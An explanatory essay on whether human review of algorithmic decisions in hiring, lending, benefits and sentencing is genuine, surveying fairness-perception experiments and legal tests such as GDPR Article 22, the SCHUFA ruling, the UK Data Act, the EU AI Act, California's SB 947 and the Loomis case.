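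Perceived benevolence largely explained the differences. Merz and colleagues use the term "hybrid dysphoria" for people's discomfort when it is unclear how the human and the AI work together. Such discomfort is plausible, since a claimant who gets a letter from "our team, supported by AI" may not know whom to persuade. But 224 people is a small sample for comparing three decision-makers with and without explanations, and the result needs replication before anyone bases policy on it.

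By contrast, Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, reported at the same conference that people viewed legal decisions by a human judge and an AI together much as they viewed decisions by a human judge alone. They rated AI judges significantly less fair, both in procedure and in how they treated people. Most people know roughly what a judge does, which may have left less doubt about who was in charge.

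### What 1,919 job seekers chose

Wang and colleagues ran the largest experiment on what applicants prefer. In this conjoint experiment, each of 1,919 American job seekers saw eight pairs of hiring systems with randomly assigned features and chose which system in each pair they would rather have evaluate them.

In each system, either the AI decided alone, a human decided with suggestions from the AI, or a human decided among the applicants who had passed the AI's screening. The systems wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants. Each might also offer an explanation, a human evaluation from the start for anyone who asked, a human review after a rejection, and an independent audit for bias.

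Because the features were assigned at random, systems with a human did not differ on average in other respects from systems without one. If people chose them more often, the human must have been the reason. Job seekers chose a system 32% of the time when the AI decided alone and 60% of the time when it made suggestions to a human. The table gives the effect of each feature.

| Change to the hiring system | Rise in the chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
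|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| AI screens first and a human decides among the rest, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| Human review after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Human evaluation available from the start | 12.9 |
| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |

Taken together, the two arrangements with a human raised the chance by 27.2 points. This effect was statistically indistinguishable from that of a change that would save 20 of every 100 qualified applicants from a wrongful rejection. Job seekers' preference for a human decision-maker seems to be widespread, and it was about as strong among people whom an AI had already evaluated.

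The second row of the table is the arrangement described earlier, in which software rejects most applicants before a recruiter sees them. It still kept about 90% of the advantage of having a human decide every case. Job seekers preferred having the AI only make suggestions, but by just 3 points. That margin did not grow with the error rate, although a qualified applicant has more reason to want a human to see her file when the screening is bad. Job seekers may have responded mainly to the words "human decides".

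These were hypothetical choices, and a job seeker who needs work can't always act on them. Participants' average agreement that employers have the right to use AI in hiring was 2.85 out of 5, but their average intention to apply to such employers was 3.24. An employer therefore can't take a large number of applications as proof that applicants accept its use of AI.

### Whether an appeal is worth more when mistakes are common

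Wang and colleagues estimated that the effect of an appeal on a system's chance of being chosen differed by only 0.1 points between more and less accurate systems. If people wanted an appeal only to correct mistakes, the difference should have been about 14 points, assuming an appeal reverses half of all wrongful rejections. Such an appeal would save 5 of every 100 qualified applicants when the error rate is 10%, and 15 when it is 30%. Each point off the error rate raised a system's chance of being chosen by about 1.4 points, so the appeal should add about 7 points in the more accurate system and 21 in the less accurate one.

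A small or noisy experiment can easily miss a real change, so an estimate near zero isn't enough to show that nothing changed. The researchers therefore used an equivalence test. In a plan published before they examined the data, they said they would treat a change of up to 5 points in either direction as negligible. They then calculated a 90% confidence interval for the change and checked whether all of it lay within those limits. If it does, the data are evidence against a change of 5 points or more in either direction, with a 5% risk of error for each direction.

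The appeal passed easily, with an interval from −2.0 to 2.2 points. The option of a human evaluation from the start and the bias audit also passed. Human involvement failed because it appeared to lose 4.6 points of its value as the error rate rose from 10% to 30%, with an interval from −6.7 to −2.5. This is the opposite of what error correction predicts. But the researchers found no clear change with a different statistical model, so they do not conclude that a human matters less when the system makes more errors.

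The test shows that the value of an appeal hardly changed, but not why. Job seekers may doubt that appeals work, for instance. If they expected an appeal to reverse only one wrongful rejection in 20, its value should rise by only about 1.4 points, which is inside the interval. But on that assumption, correcting mistakes would account for less than 1 of the 15 points that the appeal was worth in the most accurate system. The rest would need another explanation. (Wang and colleagues warn against treating their effects as exchange rates, so this calculation is only a rough check.)

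Job seekers could also believe that appeals become less effective as errors increase, or that a system that allows appeals makes fewer errors than its stated rate. Wang and colleagues accept that their design can't rule out either possibility.

Self-interest could produce the same pattern. The error rate covers only qualified applicants, but an appeal gives everyone a second chance, including people the employer was right to reject. Someone who wants the job may value that chance whatever the error rate is. The result therefore counts against the idea that people want appeals to correct mistakes, but it is weaker evidence against the broader instrumental account, in which they want a better outcome for themselves.

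It is also possible that people counted each system's good points without working out how they combine. In that case, no feature would change much in value as the error rate rose, and only human involvement did. After the task, 92% of participants correctly said that the error rate had varied, so they had noticed it, but they may not have considered how many rejections an appeal could reverse.

### Why the experiments disagree

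Yurrita and colleagues offer two reasons why they found an effect in 2025 when earlier experiments had not. One is that their AI advised a civil servant who evaluated each flagged case, whereas the people in most earlier experiments supervised an AI. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's results partly support this explanation. The official had the final say in both their high- and low-involvement procedures. The procedures differed only in how often the official analysed the facts, and that difference changed the ratings.

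The other reason is that people answered 17 questions about the decision-maker's ability, benevolence and integrity before they rated fairness. Asking whether an AI system means well is a little odd, and someone who has just answered "no" several times may then rate fairness lower than they otherwise would. People in the loan experiment did not answer these questions first, so part of the difference between the two studies may come from the questionnaires.

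The loan experiment was also fairly small, with about 130 people in each group. It would usually have missed an effect as small as the one in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's study, where an official with low involvement scored 0.20 above the computer alone.

Forced choices probably make the effect look larger than single ratings do. Suppose 100 applicants would each rate a human decision 5.0 and an AI decision 4.9. The average difference would be only 0.1, but all 100 would pick the human if they had to choose. An experiment by Nagtegaal, which Yurrita and colleagues describe, fits this. For complex tasks, people preferred a combination of human and AI when they saw it next to the alternative, but not when separate groups each rated one arrangement.

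Wang and colleagues also asked job seekers to rate how acceptable each system was, and the features ranked in much the same order. But participants rated the systems in pairs, side by side, so the ratings don't show how they would have judged one alone. Mrs Doyle encounters only one procedure, so ratings of a system seen alone are probably a better guide to how she would react. Choices between systems may better predict what she would say if the council consulted her before buying the software.

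The order in which the AI and the human act seems to matter less. Wang and colleagues cite Jiang and colleagues (2023) as evidence that a procedure seems less just when the AI has more power than people think its abilities warrant. That fits the job seekers' preference for an AI that suggests over one that screens, but that preference was 3 points, too small to explain much of the 27-point effect. None of the job seekers' options had the human look first, as Pritchard did when he read the file before the score.

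Higher stakes do not seem to be the explanation either. Participants in the loan experiment considered a house loan more important than a holiday loan, but the employee made no more difference to the house loan than to the holiday loan. The review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reports that 56% of people found automated risk assessment for parole unacceptable and 57% said the same of automated CV screening, although parole decides whether someone stays in prison. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite research by Araujo and colleagues in which people thought automated decisions fairer than human ones when the consequences were severe.

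The type of task may matter more than the stakes. In an experiment by Lee (2018), which the same review describes, people judged algorithms and humans similarly for mechanical tasks such as scheduling work, but thought algorithms less fair than humans for hiring and evaluating workers. This could explain why job seekers wanted a human so much, but it doesn't help explain the loan and holiday let cases, since both decisions mix records with judgement.

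The description of the person's role explains more. People responded well to a civil servant who evaluated each case, an official who always made a separate analysis, and a human who "decides", but not to a bank employee who might or might not have seen the application. This fits Merz and colleagues' suggestion that hybrids do badly when it is unclear what the human does. To test this, researchers could keep the case and the software the same and describe the officer to one group as reading every file, to another as confirming most recommendations within seconds, and to a third simply as "involved". If the third group gave the lowest ratings, that would support Merz and colleagues' account. If its ratings were close to the first group's, that would suggest that people assume the officer is conscientious when they aren't told what the officer does.

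### Appeals, reasons and audits

The results of the loan experiment also differ from the job seekers' views on appeals. Kim's right to contest the refusal mattered and the employee didn't, while job seekers valued a human decision-maker considerably more than a review after rejection. The questions probably explain some of this difference. One of the seven questions about the bank's procedure was whether a decision could be corrected, and the right to contest had a far larger effect on that answer than on the other six. Also, participants whose version had no appeal read that Kim could not contest the refusal because of time constraints, which may have annoyed them.

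The right to contest had a smaller effect on ratings of voice. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated Kim's opportunity to be heard at an average of −1.84 with no appeal, −0.81 if Kim could object and send more information to the same system, and −0.65 if a new person reviewed the decision. Ratings of Kim's influence over the outcome also stayed well below zero, even though participants recognised that Kim had an appeal.

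Participants did not clearly prefer either kind of appeal overall, although an unplanned analysis suggested that they considered review by a new person more ethical. Wang and colleagues mention a study by Lyons and colleagues in which rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out. A slow review by a person might therefore please applicants less than a council or bank expects.

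Giving reasons can partly close the gap in perceived fairness between automated and human decisions. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, asked 4,250 people in Germany about three official decisions, such as whether an Afghan asylum seeker in Cologne could move to a centre in Hamburg to be near his sister. Some participants read that a person had made the decision and others that it was automated. Some got no reasons, some were told only that the decision followed the applicable regulations, and others read the general rule. The rule appeared either alone or with an explanation of how it applied to the case, which gave either the cause of the decision or what would have had to be different for another result.

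People thought automated decisions less fair than human ones overall. Reasons specific to the case made both seem fairer, but they helped automated decisions more, so the gap narrowed and in some cases effectively closed. People also found decisions fairer when given individual reasons than when given only the general rule. This suggests the council could improve its letters fairly cheaply by including specific reasons, such as "we reduced your award because your son's bank still has your address". Mrs Doyle would find that fairer than a reference to the regulations, and she would know exactly what to dispute.

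Job seekers valued the bias audit least. An audit checks for unequal treatment of groups, whereas an individual applicant can use an appeal or an explanation. An audit could still protect more people than any other feature, since it might reveal a fault that no single applicant could notice. Job seekers' preferences are therefore a poor guide to which safeguards an employer should pay for.

### Being more than a number

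The German results suggest that people object less to automation if the decision shows some sign of attention to their own case. An earlier study by Binns and colleagues (2018) is consistent with this. Its title comes from the complaint that an algorithmic decision reduces "a human being to a percentage". According to Yurrita and colleagues, people in that study thought it unacceptable to base a decision about one person on statistics about others, and described automated decisions as impersonal and dehumanising.

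Newman and colleagues (2020) applied a similar idea to decisions about employees. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, removing bias against a group does not always make a process seem fair to people if the process also overlooks their individual circumstances. That may be another reason the audit did so badly. Chun and colleagues (2024) connect people's objections to algorithmic evaluation with its failure to provide respectful treatment and individual consideration.

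For the holiday-let experiment, Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 21 people who rent out their homes to visitors. Many were happy for an AI system to process records and pick out suspicious addresses, and most of them thought efficiency was the main reason to use one. They wanted a civil servant to catch mistakes caused by outdated databases, hear the owner's side and understand the "shades" of a case. One wanted to "talk to someone that can understand what I'm afraid of".

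Not everyone wants this much personal attention. In the loan experiment, 44 participants saw advantages in a standard process that treats everyone equally, and 40 thought the process was well founded because it relied on facts. Only 17 said the bank should sometimes consider individual circumstances. Whether applicants prefer a system that looks only at records or a person who will listen may depend on whether they have a good record or something to explain.

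Job seekers barely objected to an AI that rejects people before a human sees them, which suggests that individual consideration isn't their only reason for wanting a human. Some may not have noticed what the arrangement would mean for them. Others may have valued the human as a mark of respect, or as someone who could be held to account. Wang and colleagues say that concern for standing, concern for dignity and distrust of unaccountable systems would all lead to the choices they observed, so their experiment can't separate these motives.

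### When the human does very little

All these experiments measure perceptions, which an organisation can improve by adding a person who does almost nothing. In Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's experiment, adding an official who usually relied on the computer raised the fairness rating by 0.20, compared with 0.56 for one who always analysed the facts. The less involved official thus produced more than a third of the increase, even though the description made clear that this official often didn't look at the facts.

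An organisation that was less open about its human review could probably get higher fairness ratings. Suppose one council gives its officers an hour for each claim and another gives them four seconds, but both tell claimants that "a trained officer makes every decision". A survey based on that statement would produce the same ratings for both, because people can't react to a difference they haven't been told about. The council that allows four seconds might even be rated fairer if it decided claims sooner, since many participants in the loan experiment considered speed part of fairness.

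Few participants had anything to lose, either. Most judged an invented procedure or a decision about somebody else, and even the job seekers were not waiting for an answer. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research which found that the fairness of a procedure matters most to people who get a bad result, and evidence that people affected by a decision react differently from onlookers. Mrs Doyle might think well of the council's procedure when she reads about it in a leaflet, but much less of it once she loses £30 a week and learns that Pritchard never opened her letter. She could then feel worse than if the council had told her from the start that software made the decision.

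The council could survey claimants after their claims are decided and compare their answers with its records of how long the officer had the file open and whether new evidence changed the award. If claimants whose officer confirmed the recommendation in four seconds were as satisfied as those whose officer read the file, their satisfaction would not be evidence of careful review.

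## What the law counts as human involvement

Legal tests of human involvement measure different things. Some depend on whether a person took part at all, others on whether that person had the power and competence to change the result, and others on how strongly the software shaped it. An organisation can therefore pass one test and fail another with the same staff doing the same work. Claimants who read that a trained officer makes every decision have no way to find out how long the officer spends on each one. A court can demand the records, and the law it is applying determines what it looks for in them.

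### The word "solely" in Article 22

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must offer human intervention, a chance for the person to express their point of view, and a way to contest the decision.

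Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities finalised in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. Routinely applying automated results without any actual influence on them does not count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If "solely" were read literally, an officer who pressed "Confirm" after four seconds would take the decision outside Article 22, because the software would no longer have acted alone. The authorities rejected that reading, but their guidelines do not bind courts.

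Article 22's safeguards apply only to decisions that the law counts as automated. If a person's involvement counts, the decision subject cannot use Article 22 to demand human intervention or contest the result, although she may have a right of appeal under other laws. An organisation can therefore reduce its obligations by adding a reviewer. Ruschemeier and Hondrich, whose work Spatola describes, argue that the law's division between automated and human decisions is too simple, since automation bias can distort a process that a human supposedly controls.

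### When the score is the decision

In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled in case C-634/21, which concerned a woman who was refused a loan after the lender received a poor credit score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA described its method in general terms but would not reveal how it weighted her data, because it considered the weighting a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied scores and that its customers made the decisions.

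The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. No person took part in the calculation, so the decision was solely automated. The score also had a significant effect on the applicant because the lender followed it in practice. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal in almost every loan application.

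The judges were worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could have asked the lender to explain the score, but the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. SCHUFA knew but would have had no duty to tell her. Treating the score as the decision puts the duty on the organisation that has the information.

SCHUFA is the clearest example of a test based on influence. A bank employee may have full authority to approve a loan after a low score, but if employees hardly ever do so, Article 22 still applies to the credit agency. But the Court did not say how strong the influence has to be. It also relied on the German court's account of how often refusals followed low scores, which shows that the banks' decisions matched the scores but not necessarily that the scores influenced them.

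It is also uncertain how far the ruling applies to an organisation that produces its own scores. The gap in protection that worried the judges would not arise, because the same organisation would hold the score and make the final decision. But it would be odd if a bank could escape Article 22 by running SCHUFA's software itself and having the same employees follow the same scores.

### Uber's fraud team

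Two Amsterdam courts disagreed about whether Uber's staff had really decided to dismiss drivers. Uber's software flagged the drivers for suspected fraud, and Uber then permanently deactivated their accounts. The company said that a specialist risk team investigated such cases and that two members had to agree before a driver's account was deactivated. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this explanation and found that the decisions were not solely automated.

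The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023. It was not convinced that Uber's employees had played much more than a symbolic part in the contested deactivations. Uber had described a procedure but had not explained enough about what the employees did in these cases or what qualifications and knowledge they had.

The appeal court's approach puts pressure on the company to produce evidence, which seems fair because a driver cannot know what happened inside the company's office. It also shows that a staffing chart is weak evidence of human involvement. Requiring two people to agree adds little protection if both trust the fraud flag, because they will agree very quickly.

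### Proposals to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the "Digital Omnibus", a package meant to simplify EU law, but the article has not changed so far. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the rewritten article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The wording matters because the Court said in SCHUFA that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

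Member states negotiate through the Council of the EU, which moved back towards the existing text. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early compromise that seemed to drop the new structure. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note of 17 April, explains that the next compromise also kept the prohibition and its limited exemptions but clarified the exception for contracts. A bank could rely on that exception even if one of its employees could have made the decision. This would allow more decisions to be fully automated, though the bank would still have to offer the three safeguards.

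The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, the date of the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). A month later, negotiations still could not begin because the European Parliament had not adopted its own position, according to the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's bulletin *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026).

### "Meaningful" involvement in Britain

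Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone assessing whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, the use of automated processing to evaluate or predict things about a person.

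The new provisions, which took effect in February 2026, also loosened the rules. An organisation may now make most significant decisions by software alone if it tells people about them, lets them make representations and contest the result, and provides human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

If Pritchard confirmed the cut in Mrs Doyle's housing benefit without opening her file, she would have a good argument that his involvement was not meaningful. The council would then owe her all four safeguards. If he had spent six minutes on the file and still missed her letter, the council could more plausibly say that a person had made the decision, in which case it would owe her none of them under these provisions. She could still appeal under benefits law, but a job applicant in the same position might have no comparable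 right.

It is still unclear how much time, or what kind of reading, would be enough for human involvement to count as meaningful. The Act lets a minister make regulations that specify what does and does not qualify. These regulations could settle the uncertainty, but a lenient minister could also use them to declare that a quick check is enough.

### What the EU AI Act requires of people and designers

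The EU AI Act addresses human involvement earlier, when a company designs a system and an organisation prepares to use it. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including many used for hiring, managing workers and deciding on public benefits. Under Article 14, the developer must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it. As far as appropriate, the people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias.

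Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the necessary support. Pritchard would meet the authority requirement, since he can refuse any recommendation. It is harder to say whether he has the "necessary support" when he handles sixty claims before lunch. Lack of support would probably be the best argument for a claimant in his position if the Act applied in Britain.

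These are mainly tests of power and competence. An organisation could formally satisfy them while its staff missed most of the software's errors, because neither article sets a minimum rate for catching them. The duty concerning automation bias looks especially weak, since a warning did not make the students in Puppart and Aru's experiment accept fewer wrong suggestions.

Article 6(3) of the Act also contains a test of influence, which determines whether some systems are high-risk. A system on the Act's list can avoid the strict duties if it poses no significant risk of harm, which includes not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. Software that only sorts documents into folders might qualify. A system that profiles people cannot use this exemption, so most risk scores would remain covered even if an employer said they were only advisory.

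These duties do not yet apply to high-risk systems. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament voted on 16 June to postpone them, according to Montgomery's *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), dates the amending regulation to 29 June. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems used in fields such as hiring and benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws.

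### A sentence the judge said he would have given anyway

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered whether due process allows a risk score to contribute to a prison sentence. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting, but he denied taking part in the shooting. A commercial tool called COMPAS rated him a high risk, and the judge mentioned this when he ruled out probation. Loomis objected that he could not challenge the score because the company kept its method secret, and that the score described groups of offenders although he was entitled to an individual sentence.

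The court upheld the sentence. It allowed judges to consider a COMPAS score as long as the score does not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Judges must give reasons for the sentence that are independent of the score. The report that contains the score must also carry written warnings, including one that studies have raised questions about the tool's treatment of minority offenders.

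This is a test of influence, but a judge can satisfy it by describing his own reasoning. The judge in Loomis's case said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. He may well have been right, but nobody could check, because he had never sentenced Loomis without seeing it. The Kentucky judges described earlier might also have said sincerely that the recommendation made no difference.

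### New York's weights

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that employers use to "substantially assist or replace" discretion in hiring and promotion. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including a person's judgement.

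Suppose an employer gives 40% of the marks for a software score, 40% for an interview and 20% for references. The law doesn't cover the software, because its score only equals the interview in weight. If the employer raises the score's weight to 41% and cuts the interview's to 39%, the law applies. The test is clear-cut, but it can miss most of the software's influence. If the candidates all do about equally well in the interview and have good references, the score will decide who gets the job at either weight.

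An employer covered by the law must have an independent auditor test the software for bias and must notify candidates. The notice has to explain how to request an alternative process, but employers don't have to provide one, as Wang and colleagues point out. The law also leaves employers to decide whether their software is covered. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) examined 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. The study could not determine how many of the others were breaking the law and how many had concluded that it did not apply to them.

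### Solely and primarily in California

California's SB 947, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, covers decisions to discipline or dismiss employees, but not hiring. It takes effect on 1 July 2027. Fisher Phillips' *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace* notes that Governor Newsom vetoed a similar bill, SB 7, in October 2025. Before SB 947 passed, the office of its author, Sen. McNerney, said it would be the first law of its kind in the country.

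Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If the employer relies "primarily" on the system's output, a person must corroborate the decision. If that person cannot, or concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on the system and that a person reviewed the decision. The employee can then ask for a description of their data that the system used.

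The law does not define "solely" or "primarily". Suppose software recommends dismissing a delivery driver because his van stood still for 40 minutes. If the company sends the dismissal automatically, it has relied solely on the software. If a manager runs a check and then dismisses him mainly because of the recommendation, the company has relied primarily on the software. If the manager was already about to dismiss him over three customer complaints and the recommendation only added to the case, the company has probably done neither and so owes him no notice.

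Corroboration may be a low standard, because the reviewer can use the same data that produced the output. In the driver's case, the reviewer could open the location log, see that the van stood still for 40 minutes, and confirm the dismissal without learning that a bridge had closed. She would be counting the same evidence twice, like the radiologists described earlier. The law mentions witness interviews and personnel files as possible evidence, but it doesn't require her to consult them or to ask the driver.

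SB 947 is stronger on the burden of proof. Once someone has shown that an employer used a system to make a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. Otherwise, a driver would have to prove how much a manager relied on the system. But the driver may never suspect that software was involved, because the employer notifies him only if it believes it relied primarily on the system.

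The legislature weakened the bill before passing it. Successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that earlier versions would have given workers a copy of their last 12 months of data, rather than a description of it, and let them sue for damages. In the final version, the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the bill, and the civil penalty is $500 for each violation. The driver gets the name of someone to contact but has no right to have that person reconsider the decision.

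### "The employer decides"

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used screening software from Workday, and every company rejected him. He sued Workday rather than the employers. Workday answered that its software evaluates qualifications, while the employer chooses whom to hire.

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, allowed Mobley to argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because the employers had allegedly handed it part of their traditional job of screening applicants. One rejection reached him at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which made it plausible that no person had looked at his application. Montgomery reports that on 22 June 2026 the court ruled he could also pursue claims under California civil-rights law and the Americans with Disabilities Act. He alleges, for example, that the software used gaps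 in work history as a proxy for disability. These rulings let the case continue but do not establish that Workday discriminated.

Workday and SCHUFA both argue in their defence that they supply an assessment and somebody else decides. The European judges had to decide whether a score was an automated decision. Mobley's case instead concerns who can be liable for discrimination, so a human's final approval does not automatically clear either the employer or the supplier. Montgomery points out that an employer is responsible for a discriminatory result whether it built its screening tool or bought it.

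Air Canada tried the opposite defence in 2024, after its chatbot gave a grieving passenger wrong information about a discounted fare. The airline argued before a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and the tribunal rejected the argument. Montgomery treats the two defences as versions of the same move, in which an institution blames the person or the machine, whichever suits it. That fairly describes the incentive, but a supplier can be right that its customer made the decision. If an employer ignored Workday's scores and rejected Mobley after reading his application, it would make little sense to hold Workday responsible.

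### One reviewer who confirms 99%

A hypothetical delivery company has depots in Rotterdam, Leeds and Sacramento. Its software recommends dismissing drivers for suspected fraud, and a reviewer called Farrell decides each case. In a year she receives 1,000 recommendations and confirms 990.

We can conclude very little from the 99% figure alone, because Farrell may have caught every error if the software was wrong ten times, but missed at least 90 if it was wrong 100 times. The table lists the further evidence each test would require. The rows for New York's law and *Loomis* assume that the same figure came from a recruiter and a judge, respectively, because New York's law does not cover dismissals and *Loomis* concerned a criminal sentence.

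| Test | What has to be established | Evidence needed beyond the 99% |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Whether her review was more than a token gesture | What she read, how long she took, her training, and whether managers accepted her ten overrides |
| SCHUFA | Whether the company draws strongly on the software's output | Her decisions on similar files when she cannot see the recommendation |
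| UK Act of 2025 | Whether her involvement was meaningful, considering the extent of profiling | Records of her review, and how much of the case against each driver came from profiling |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Whether the system's design and her employer allow effective oversight | The system's instructions and screens, her training and authority, and her caseload |
| SB 947 | Whether the company relied on the output solely, primarily or neither | Her reasons for each dismissal, the material she used to corroborate it, and the notices sent |
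| Local Law 144 | Whether the score outweighed every other criterion or overruled other conclusions | The employer's scoring rules and how the recruiter applied them |
| *Loomis* | Whether the score determined the sentence | Independent reasons given in court for each sentence |

Timesheets would be a good first check on Farrell's account. Suppose she says she spends 40 minutes on each file, reading the driver's records and telephoning him. At that rate, the year's thousand files would take about 667 hours. If her timesheets show only 60 hours on this work, she averaged 3.6 minutes per file, and most of the calls cannot have happened.

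In 3.6 minutes, Farrell could check that the location log matched the accusation. A Californian court might accept that as corroboration, while a Dutch court that followed the Uber ruling might call it symbolic, so the company could be complying with the law in Sacramento and breaking it in Rotterdam. In Leeds, the company could lawfully let the software decide alone if it gave drivers the four safeguards. The main risk there is that it withheld those safeguards because it believed Farrell's involvement was meaningful.

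Suppose the timesheets do show 667 hours. The company also hides the recommendation in 100 files chosen at random from those it would normally send her, and she dismisses 60 of those drivers. Had she seen the recommendation, she would have dismissed about 99. Her review is genuine, and she has the power and competence to change the result, but the recommendation still accounts for about 39 dismissals per 100 files. Her review would probably pass a test of power and competence but would have more trouble with a test of influence. The experiment would not show whether the extra dismissals were right.

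### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, thinks that most rules of this kind wrongly assume people can oversee an algorithm effectively. He argues that the evidence, including much of the research on over-reliance described earlier, suggests that they cannot. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies from various countries, all of which make this assumption. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some emphasise that officials must keep their discretion, and some require human input to be meaningful.

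He also argues that the policies do harm because they make flawed systems seem acceptable. When critics object to an unreliable or unjust tool that a public body wants to use, the body replies that a person will make the final decision. The tool then goes into use unrepaired, and the public believes in a safeguard that does not work. *Loomis* seems to fit this pattern, since the court knew of serious doubts about COMPAS and responded by warning the judges who would use it.

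The claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too strong if it covers every task. Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, who could draw on what callers had told them, did not follow many faulty scores. Green's argument is much stronger where the reviewer has only the software's data and a few minutes, as Farrell may. His point about legitimacy also depends on whether public bodies would have bought the tools without the oversight rule. If they would have, the rule gives them a better excuse but does not cause the harm.

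### The person who absorbs the blame

Someone in Farrell's position may also take the blame when the system fails. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person in this role. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that a human operator who had little control over a technological system can similarly protect it by absorbing the moral and legal responsibility for an accident.

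One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A light on the control panel went out, and operators took this to mean that a valve had closed. It meant only that the plant had sent the valve a signal to close, and the valve was stuck open. Early accounts put much of the blame on the operators. Elish also discusses the Air France crash of 2009, in which the autopilot disconnected and suddenly returned control to pilots who had little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

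Mistakes in an office are harder to notice than mistakes in a cockpit, and they usually harm the person the decision is about. But the log would record 990 dismissals under Farrell's name. Montgomery observes that such a record shows approval as a human decision without showing whether the reviewer had any other practical choice. If a tribunal finds that 90 drivers were wrongly dismissed, the company can retrain or dismiss Farrell and keep both the software and the caseload. Laws that require a named, competent reviewer could make this easier, unless they also hold the employer responsible for the reviewer's working conditions.

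Some reviewers are still to blame under Elish's account. If Farrell had 40 minutes for each file and spent the time on her phone, she would be largely at fault.

### Putting the duty on the institution

Green proposes replacing human oversight with institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm for a decision, a public body would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that any human oversight it relies on works. The public and its representatives would then review the justification and evidence, and could refuse permission. Some American states have adopted parts of this approach. Spatola cites a policy brief on Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana, which describes inventories of AI systems, impact assessments and central governance alongside human review.

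The weakness of Green's proposal is that an institution can rubber-stamp its own assessment, just as Pritchard rubber-stamps a claim. Article 27 of the AI Act will require public bodies to describe their human oversight measures before they use most high-risk systems, but Uber gave the Amsterdam courts roughly that kind of description. Green's demand for evidence is therefore the more valuable part of his proposal.

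Mrs Doyle's council could gather such evidence before it bought the software. It could give 20 officers 50 old claims each, with false records planted in ten of them, and have the officers work at the pace the job would require. If they caught three of the ten on average, the council would know that its check would miss most wrongful cuts of this kind. It could then give officers more time, show them the disputed record, or abandon the plan. Somebody would still have to choose a pass mark, and that choice should be public, because a council that wants to save money might accept three in ten.

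A single test before launch would also make the officers look better at catching errors than they are in routine work, because they would be fresh and probably aware of being watched. Spatola recommends testing whether people can still detect a system's failures after repeated exposure to it, and monitoring over-reliance once it is in use. The council could do both by planting false records from time to time, provided it stopped any cut that resulted.

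Other reformers put more weight on rights that the person affected by a decision can use. Wang and colleagues note that a nominal human in the loop gives an applicant nothing to invoke. An applicant can invoke a right to contest the decision, and a court can enforce that right without measuring how hard the reviewer thought. If the company had to show each driver the location log and hear his answer before dismissing him, the driver held up by the bridge could explain the delay, whether Farrell had spent 40 minutes on his file or none.

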